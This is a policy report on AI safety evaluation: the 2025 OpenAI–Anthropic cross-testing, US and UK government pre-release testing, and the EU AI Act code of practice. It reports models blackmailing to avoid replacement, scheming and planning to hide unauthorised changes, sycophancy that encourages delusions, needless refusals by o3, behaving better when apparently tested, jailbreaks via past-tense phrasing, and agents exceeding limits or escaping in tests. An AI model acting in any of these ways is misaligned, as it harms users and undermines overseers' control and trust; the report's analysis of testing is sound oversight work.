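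OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks by disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. An automatic grader scored Claude below o3 and o4-mini overall, but OpenAI's staff read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which had marked some tactful refusals as harmful answers. Claude's main weakness was requests phrased in the past tense. When asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both Claude models gave a list, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

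The clearest difference was in false statements. OpenAI asked factual questions with web search switched off, and the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of them. On short general-knowledge questions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each refused about a third of the history questions, but Opus 4 refused 62 per cent of the music questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent. In a separate test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On the general-knowledge questions, o3 and Claude had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, which suggests that they differed mainly in how often they guessed.

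OpenAI also used 13 staged scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, to see whether a model would break a rule and lie about it. In one, the model learns that its research funding depends on a success rate staying low, and it can plant a bug that lowers the figure. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning enabled schemed more. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average scheming rate below 25 per cent for every model. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

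### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic had an AI agent, a version of Claude, play the user in more than a thousand long conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with serious crimes when their instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more and often needed an elaborate excuse. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious, but o3 needlessly refused requests in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. In a second experiment, in which an agent made 50 short investigations of each model, o3 was no better than the Claude models, so its lead in the first experiment depended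 partly on the method.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In the worst cases, models encouraged apparent delusions, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. They usually first suggested that the user get help, but went along with the user's beliefs after a few turns. GPT-4.1 praised the courage of a simulated user who had come off psychiatric medication and believed a friend could put out streetlights by walking under them. Even o3 sometimes failed. It gave a cancer patient detailed advice on gathering evidence that a doctor was poisoning her, and didn't question her increasingly implausible story.

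Anthropic's report also draws on a staged test in which a model can blackmail an official to avoid being replaced. A chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison shows blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Opus 4 and 80 per cent for GPT-4.1. The rates for the reasoning models, 9 per cent for o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini, are not comparable because Anthropic had to alter the test for them. Bowman and colleagues treat the test as proof that a model can behave this way, not as a measure of how often it would.

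These results are for older models. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports came out, and both companies have replaced their models several times since. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that the later GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful things.

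### Tests that are hardest on their makers' models

Both reports warn against exact comparisons. The table shows what was unequal in each test and which company's models probably gained from it.

| Test | Tester | Source of inequality | Probable beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | Human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed them on the others | Anthropic |
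| General-knowledge questions | OpenAI | The questions' designers chose them to be hard for ChatGPT | Anthropic |
| Scheming scenarios | OpenAI | Developers tuned most of them to trip up OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | Anthropic |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | The automatic grader made more mistakes about Claude | OpenAI |
| Misuse and sycophancy | Anthropic | Claude ran without its extended reasoning, while o3 and o4-mini always reason | Unclear, since reasoning did not always make Claude safer |
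| Blackmail | Anthropic | Anthropic designed the scenarios around Claude's known faults | OpenAI |
| Hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Anthropic's software did not keep the models' reasoning between turns | OpenAI, whose models looked less able to sabotage |

Most of these tests were hardest for models from the company that built the tests. This is to be expected, because a developer builds tests around faults it already knows about. A rival's model can therefore pass them and still have faults that nobody has written a test for.

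Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and the unfamiliar tools also caused problems for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, often when a model said it would use a tool and then stopped. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the software. It also published no scores for strategic deception, because its agent and its judge both had difficulty with those scenarios.

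The companies also had unequal access. OpenAI could quote Opus 4's reasoning, including a passage where the model planned how to avoid admitting an unauthorised change. Anthropic couldn't run any test that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore had a better chance of catching a model that planned to deceive and then behaved well.

### What each company learned

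Neither company named a dangerous flaw in its own models that was new to it. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found room for improvement in several areas, but said these generally matched its existing research priorities. It found the work most novel on subjects it had not focused on, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press on its own initiative. GPT-4.1 did so in one scenario, after discovering that luxury hotels were getting water while children in slums went thirsty. Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic learned about its own models' limitations from OpenAI's results, but they do not say which limitations were new.

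Both companies also found weaknesses in their own tests. OpenAI found that its grader misjudged a style of refusal more common in Claude, and Anthropic found that its software was poorly suited to models it had not been built for. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss both problems. OpenAI concluded that shared testing software would make later rounds easier, and that independent bodies such as the British and American institutes could be especially useful here.

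### A hostage on each side

Each company had a reason to be fair because the other was testing its models too. If Anthropic had exaggerated the faults of GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have done the same to Claude. They also exchanged results before publishing them, which gave both a chance to object. Anyone could already buy access to the models, so little besides reputation was at stake. In the payoff table earlier in this report, this counts as low exposure.

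The published findings give little sign that OpenAI and Anthropic tacitly agreed to go easy on each other, which is a risk when two companies can hurt each other. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 gave detailed steps for preparing a biological weapon, and OpenAI published Opus 4's plans to mislead. Readers cannot check whether either company left out a test that would have embarrassed the other, because each company chose its own tests.

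A rival also has a commercial interest in the results. VentureBeat presented the findings as a guide to what businesses should add to their evaluations of GPT-5, so the findings could affect sales. OpenAI used its report to promote GPT-5 and cited Anthropic's good results for o3 as support for its own approach to reasoning models. This isn't dishonest, but a public institute would have had no product to promote. But few outsiders know as much about how such models fail as the staff of another frontier developer.

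Competition also limits what a rival may see. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says Anthropic and OpenAI worry that even independent evaluators could take secrets to competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations that don't sell a competing model access to material such as source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A rival is unlikely to get similar access, so reciprocal testing will probably remain limited to finished products.

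### The access Anthropic withdrew

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and it accused OpenAI's technical staff of using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. WIRED reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on programming, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

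OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. It called the decision disappointing and said Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) takes this promise to cover OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify.

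Anthropic had already withdrawn most of Windsurf's access to Claude in June, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company, which makes programming tools. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

Despite the dispute, the two companies published together 26 days later. They evidently trusted each other enough for a limited exercise, but not much more. Permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to tell apart. If OpenAI asks Claude and an unreleased GPT-5 the same questions about self-harm, the comparison may make GPT-5 safer, but it may also make GPT-5 a stronger competitor. Anthropic sees only the questions and has to guess their purpose. As long as access depends on the tested company's goodwill, that company can end the testing whenever it likes.

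### Talks about a second round

In 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 relayed in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

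Such a contract could make it harder for either side to withdraw access during a dispute. The promise about data would address the fear that a tester might train its own model on what it collected. But the tests would still have come after customers had the models, and lawyers would still have had to consider competition law.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. The Information's original article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places the near-agreement before the summer's cybersecurity incidents. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a commentary on an investment site, said the deal had failed after reaching the contract stage. Neither company has announced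 an agreement or published a second round of results.

The 2025 exercise was a modest case of cooperating on Himmelman's scale, since the models were already public and the work lasted only weeks. It fell short of collaborating because neither company set out to train the other's testers.

Anthropic expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing. Bowman and colleagues found that it took a lot of organising and required experience with unfamiliar models, and they thought it more practical to release test materials for anyone to use. Anthropic later did this with Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. Neither the 2025 exercise nor the proposed contract would have let Anthropic test OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI could run Petri on them itself, but it would then be judging its own models.

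## Governments testing models before release: the US and UK agreements

Government scientists in the United States and Britain test AI models before release, a practice called pre-deployment evaluation. In both countries, the testing depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, tested each other's models only after release.

### From two companies to five

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company. The institute would get major new models before and after their release, work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and suggest improvements in consultation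 with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that such memoranda are not legally binding.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the government had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI plan. xAI's signature matters because the company isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so it doesn't receive the Forum's warnings. Amazon and Meta are members, but neither announcement covers them.

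In June, President Trump added a second route with an executive order on advanced AI and security. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | August 2024 agreements | May 2026 agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with the older two renegotiated | Any developer of a "covered frontier model" that opts in |
| Government side | The institute at NIST | The same body under a new name, with evaluators from other agencies | The Treasury and two security agencies design the process |
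| Main subject | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | National security risks and the state of international competition | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Compulsory? | No | No | No |

Neither of NIST's announcements specifies how early a company must hand over a model or how long the testers may keep it.

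### A centre without a law of its own

The American institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. Congress has never passed a law establishing it or defining its duties, so each administration can reshape it without a vote. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

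The institute's mission changed along with its name. In 2024 NIST described its purpose as advancing the science of AI safety. In 2026 NIST described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, research and good practice, and put national security first. Much of the testing fits either description, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens both safety and security. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

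Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also relies on voluntary access. Leading developers agreed to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the institute has since made arrangements with individual companies. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and directed it towards crime and national security. The Americans did much the same four months later.

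The main difference between the US centre and the British institute is funding. The US centre still gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Britain therefore spends roughly $80 million a year testing models that mostly come from American companies.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and the US centre wants to know whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

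The developer first gives the evaluators an early version of the model. According to NIST, developers frequently also provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. With the safeguards off, the evaluators can have the model attack a simulated control system and count how many steps it completes, without refusals obscuring what it can do. They can then try jailbreaks on the normal version to find out how hard it is for an outsider to get the same capability from it.

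The evaluators also need the developer's technical staff to explain how to connect the model to its tools and how much computing power it needs to perform at its best. Otherwise a capable model may fail for trivial reasons and look harmless. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's models had trouble using Anthropic's testing software, which was unfamiliar to them.

The government adds people the developer cannot hire and knowledge it cannot otherwise get. The US centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government specialists who regularly give the centre feedback. When the taskforce launched in November 2024, its members came from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across the government may also take part in the tests. In tests of risks to the power grid, for example,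 an energy specialist might know which failures are hard to reverse, and an intelligence analyst might know what a hostile state has already tried.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so evaluators can build classified knowledge into their questions. Because those questions are secret, a developer may learn that its model gave dangerous help without learning exactly what the help was. The company would then have to fix a fault it can't fully see, unless some of its engineers have security clearance.

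The agencies that took part see the results, and the centre gives the developer feedback. The public sees the results only if the centre or the developer publishes them.

If the results are bad, the developer can choose to repair the model, add filters, limit the release to selected customers, or release it anyway. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a launch. The government would at least have some warning, and could use the time to tell power companies which weaknesses to fix.

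### What the tests have found

The American and British institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best of the other models compared solved 35 per cent. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both reports appeared after the companies had released the models, too late for the first customers. The scores are now only of historical interest, because later models are far more capable.

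The 2025 tests had clearer effects. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the two institutes had found in their products. The US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with other tricks to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institutes also found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and one of these led the company to redesign part of them.

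These repairs are the best public evidence that government testing makes products safer, because each was a response to a specific finding. But the accounts come mainly from the companies, which have more reason to publicise flaws they fixed than flaws they did not fix.

By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't say how many different models were evaluated, how many tests took place before release, or how often a developer changed anything as a result. The evaluations could have been anything from repeated runs of a short standard test to thorough investigations.

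In Britain's July 2026 tests, some models went beyond the limits set for them, which showed that testing can itself be dangerous. A developer that gives an evaluator an unrestricted model depends on the evaluator to contain it. Realistic conditions make the results more informative but also make a mistake more likely to harm people outside the test.

### Thirty days under a secret framework

The June order concerns models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, explains that the Treasury had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The tests set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days of early access.

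A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen essential services against attack. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

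Whether 30 days is enough depends on the test. Evaluators with a prepared set of hacking exercises can run them in days. Studying whether a model helps beginners in a biology laboratory takes much longer, because the beginners have to be recruited and then do the work. But developers keep altering a model until shortly before its release, so a test done three months earlier may cover a version nobody will use. NIST's agreements partly solve this by providing for access after release. Testers can then look for slower or less familiar dangers, though some customers may already have misused the model.

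Officials finished the framework on schedule in early August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing, and that it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House still had not published it in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that nobody has to publish results or disclose which companies took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model.

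### Can testing by consent work?

A developer can refuse access when it most expects a bad result. It can also leave the arrangement, as Anthropic showed when it cut off OpenAI's use of Claude during their dispute. Supporters of voluntary testing can answer that companies have so far joined the American scheme and that none has publicly left it. The companies gain expertise they lack, and refusing might encourage Congress to pass a law.

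If participation is secret, customers can't avoid the companies that refused to submit their models. Officials would still know who refused, which may matter to a company that wants government contracts. But a developer confident that officials won't retaliate would lose very little by refusing. Publishing only the names of participants would give developers more reason to take part without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

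The US centre used to release reports on how safely certain systems performed, but it has stopped publishing its research altogether, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. As with the Forum's warnings, there are good reasons to keep some results secret, and companies may share less with testers who publish everything. But those reasons don't explain why the centre stopped entirely. If a careful summary was safe to publish before, it could presumably write one now.

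New York State took a different approach in November 2026, launching a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the programme can only study what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists don't need a developer's permission to examine a product on sale, but they can't examine a model before release, when problems are easiest to fix and nobody has yet misused it.

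Another worry is that the testers come from the companies they test. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues, own shares in the company or hope to return. In April 2026 the US centre appointed Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked for frontier developers, as its director. The Associated Press reports that the government fired him within days. His tenure was too short to show whether the worry was justified. Few people outside the developers know how to test such models well, and Britain's institute has also recruited senior researchers from them. Rules on shareholdings and cooling-off periods would address much of the conflict of interest without excluding everyone who has the skill.

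His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also been acting director. Frequent changes of leadership matter more in a voluntary system than in one based on law, because companies have to trust the people they give an unprotected model to.

Political disputes further strain that trust. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. One part of the government was punishing Anthropic while another wanted early access to its models. The testing agreement evidently survived, since NIST counted it among the renegotiated agreements in May. But a company in such a dispute might reasonably wonder whether a bad test result would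 reach the officials it was fighting.

The centre's ties to the White House have also grown closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and even a better-funded centre would be of little use to customers if nobody outside the government could see its findings.

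### Proposals for compulsory review

In mid-November 2026, the United States still had no mandatory review of models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the June order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences, permits or advance clearance. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would go further. The bill went to two House committees.

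The bill would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could proceed with the release if the government missed its deadline.

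The deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely for the agency to decide. But if the agency had too few testers to meet it, models would go through unexamined, so the law would achieve little unless Congress paid for enough staff. A legal duty would have a clear advantage over the present agreements because a company could no longer withhold the model it was most worried about. It might, however, make companies less frank. A developer that now lends its engineers freely might send a lawyer with them if their answers could delay a launch.

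The administration has been more willing to demand reports after something goes wrong than to require testing before release. In October its AI task force declared that companies must disclose and repair security incidents, but it named no penalties, as Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. When the task force met in mid-November, officials discussed testing before release as voluntary, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

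Private auditors may take over some of the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories of the September White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role this leaves for government testers. Gottheimer answers that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. This is persuasive for weapons and cyberattacks, where the best test questions may be secret, but much less so for a shopping agent that books the wrong flight, which a private tester can examine just as well.

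### Cooperating, with some capacity building

NIST calls these arrangements collaborations, but on Himmelman's scale they are mainly cooperation, because the parties share models, staff and knowledge while the developer alone decides on the release.

Testing builds some expertise within government. Specialists who test unreleased models with the developers' help learn how such systems fail, and they can use this knowledge to protect a power grid or a hospital long after the test. Developers gain similar knowledge if the government lets them keep its tests and run them on later models, although they cannot keep classified ones. How much expertise the US centre retains depends on whether its specialists stay, and it lost two directors in four months in 2026.

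## The European code of practice: working together under a regulator's powers

Developers can leave the American and British testing schemes at any time, but they can avoid the duties in the European Union's AI Act only by keeping their models out of Europe. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models there have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also assess and reduce the risks, test the models, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to fulfil them.

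### Drafting and signing

The Commission, the EU's executive arm, appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. Its AI Office organised the work, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog. They included model developers, academics, safety experts, civil society groups and representatives of EU member states. The work overran its May 2025 deadline, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

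The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final version has 10. The code didn't necessarily become weaker, since drafters can merge commitments without dropping their content. The third draft also contained no key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office fixed measures of how well a company was doing. The drafters sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

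Participants also disagreed about which risks mattered. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, addressed in March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that risks to fundamental rights and democracy should be central to providers' assessments. The final code requires every signatory with such a model to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights and democratic processes appear in a longer list that signatories draw on when looking for other risks, so companies have more discretion over them.

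*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The sixth, Meta, isn't on the list, and neither is DeepSeek. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

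Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must find their own way to show they have met them. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. The code also helps the Commission hold talks with companies. In April 2026, the Commission was discussing Anthropic's cybersecurity models with the company, although they were not yet available in the EU. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reports that a spokesman cited Anthropic's commitment to the code as the framework for those talks.

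### What a signatory sends to the AI Office

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the code's chapter for the most advanced models. The table lists the main documents the chapter requires. The deadlines for first incident reports run from the day the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable | 5 business days after the company approves it |
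| Model report, which gives test results and the reasons for releasing a model | The day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office trusts the company's good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated model report | At least every 6 months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
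| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or of a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Later incident reports | Every 4 weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |

The model report is the most revealing of these documents. The company has to state when its reasons for release would no longer hold, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. But the company sets its own limits for acceptable risk, and the Office might not receive the report until the day customers get the model. The code therefore gives the Office a record of the release decision but no right to approve the release beforehand.

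The company must also have the model tested by qualified outsiders who don't depend on it financially. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests. A company can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. This exception will seldom help with a new flagship model, since the new model's scores on relevant tests generally have to be no higher than the old one's. A company can also go ahead without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then count the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. The second exception is easier to use, because few organisations can test frontier models well.

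After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Each company sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, but it may not retaliate against those who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements protect evaluators from losing access in a dispute, as OpenAI lost its access to Claude.

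The first incident report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it, and the analysis of causes can follow later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 10 days after discovery to notify the agency. For a similar breach in Europe, OpenAI would have had five days under the code to tell the AI Office, if the access counted as serious. But the chapter sets no deadline for telling the organisation whose system the model entered.

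Signatories owe each other much less. The chapter's preamble recognises the benefits of sharing test methods and infrastructure, but no commitment requires it. Signatories must consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, so a company should review its own precautions after a rival's failure. It can use a rival's model as a safe point of comparison only if it has enough information, including the model's weights, to do its own assessment of that model. Rivals are unlikely to share their weights, so most companies will use their own earlier models for comparison.

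### The powers of August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement does not start until 2027 (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

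An order to withdraw a model could cost a company more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct problems will outnumber large fines in the first year. The article also describes new ways for the AI Office to learn about problems from people outside a company's management. Engineers and contractors can report anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider.

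The Office also has more scientific help than before. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser.

### From dialogue to formal questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the requests were already in the news on the 26th. One set went to unnamed developers of some of the most advanced models. The Office asked them how they protected models from theft, what access outside evaluators got, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations,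 and how they monitored models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

It is not entirely clear how far these formal requests bind their recipients. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes information requests as legally binding, but explains that for some AI systems a company need not answer a "simple" request and can be fined only for a false or misleading answer. The August letters concerned models, and Mondaq does not make clear which rule applies to them. If an answer is inadequate, the Office can run its own tests on the model.

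In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

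KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The companies might challenge such a case, because the Act exempts some research and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply while a model is in testing but do apply if it gets out and affects the EU market. If a court disagreed, the Commission would have much less power over the kind of accident that worried it most in 2026.

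### Can a regulator be a partner?

A legal duty can stop free riding. In the earlier example of five companies, each company lost 2 on balance if it built a safety test that all could use. A fine of more than 2 for not building one would make building it worthwhile for every company. The Act puts the same pressure on companies that stay out of voluntary groups, because they must fulfil the duties behind the code even if they don't sign it. The 30 or so companies that received the second set of August requests had neither published the required summary nor joined the talks. Some may have only older models, for which companies have more time to comply. The Commission has not said whether the requests changed anything.

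Legal backing also makes the Commission less dependent on developers' goodwill. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that point, according to a spokesman quoted in Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Office can now order an evaluation of a model that the Act covers, though it has not announced one.

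The code makes companies' commitments easier to compare, because signatories have to answer the same questions about every new flagship model. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies can get similar results on a weapons test and draw different conclusions. Customers can compare even less, because they see at most a summary of the reports.

An opposite worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen without corruption if officials rely on companies to explain what is dangerous and what is practical. Developers took part in drafting the code, and some now want a larger role. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight. Uuk describes an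 open letter objecting that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calling on the EU to build the capacity to check their claims.

There is little evidence of regulatory capture so far. Independent experts drafted the code, and its performance indicators could as easily have been dropped because the measurements are immature as because companies applied pressure. A captured regulator would also be unlikely to prepare proceedings against two of the code's best-known signatories. The AI Office's lack of independent knowledge is a more serious problem. When the code came out, its chairs wrote that nobody at the office had the job of following developments in frontier AI. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

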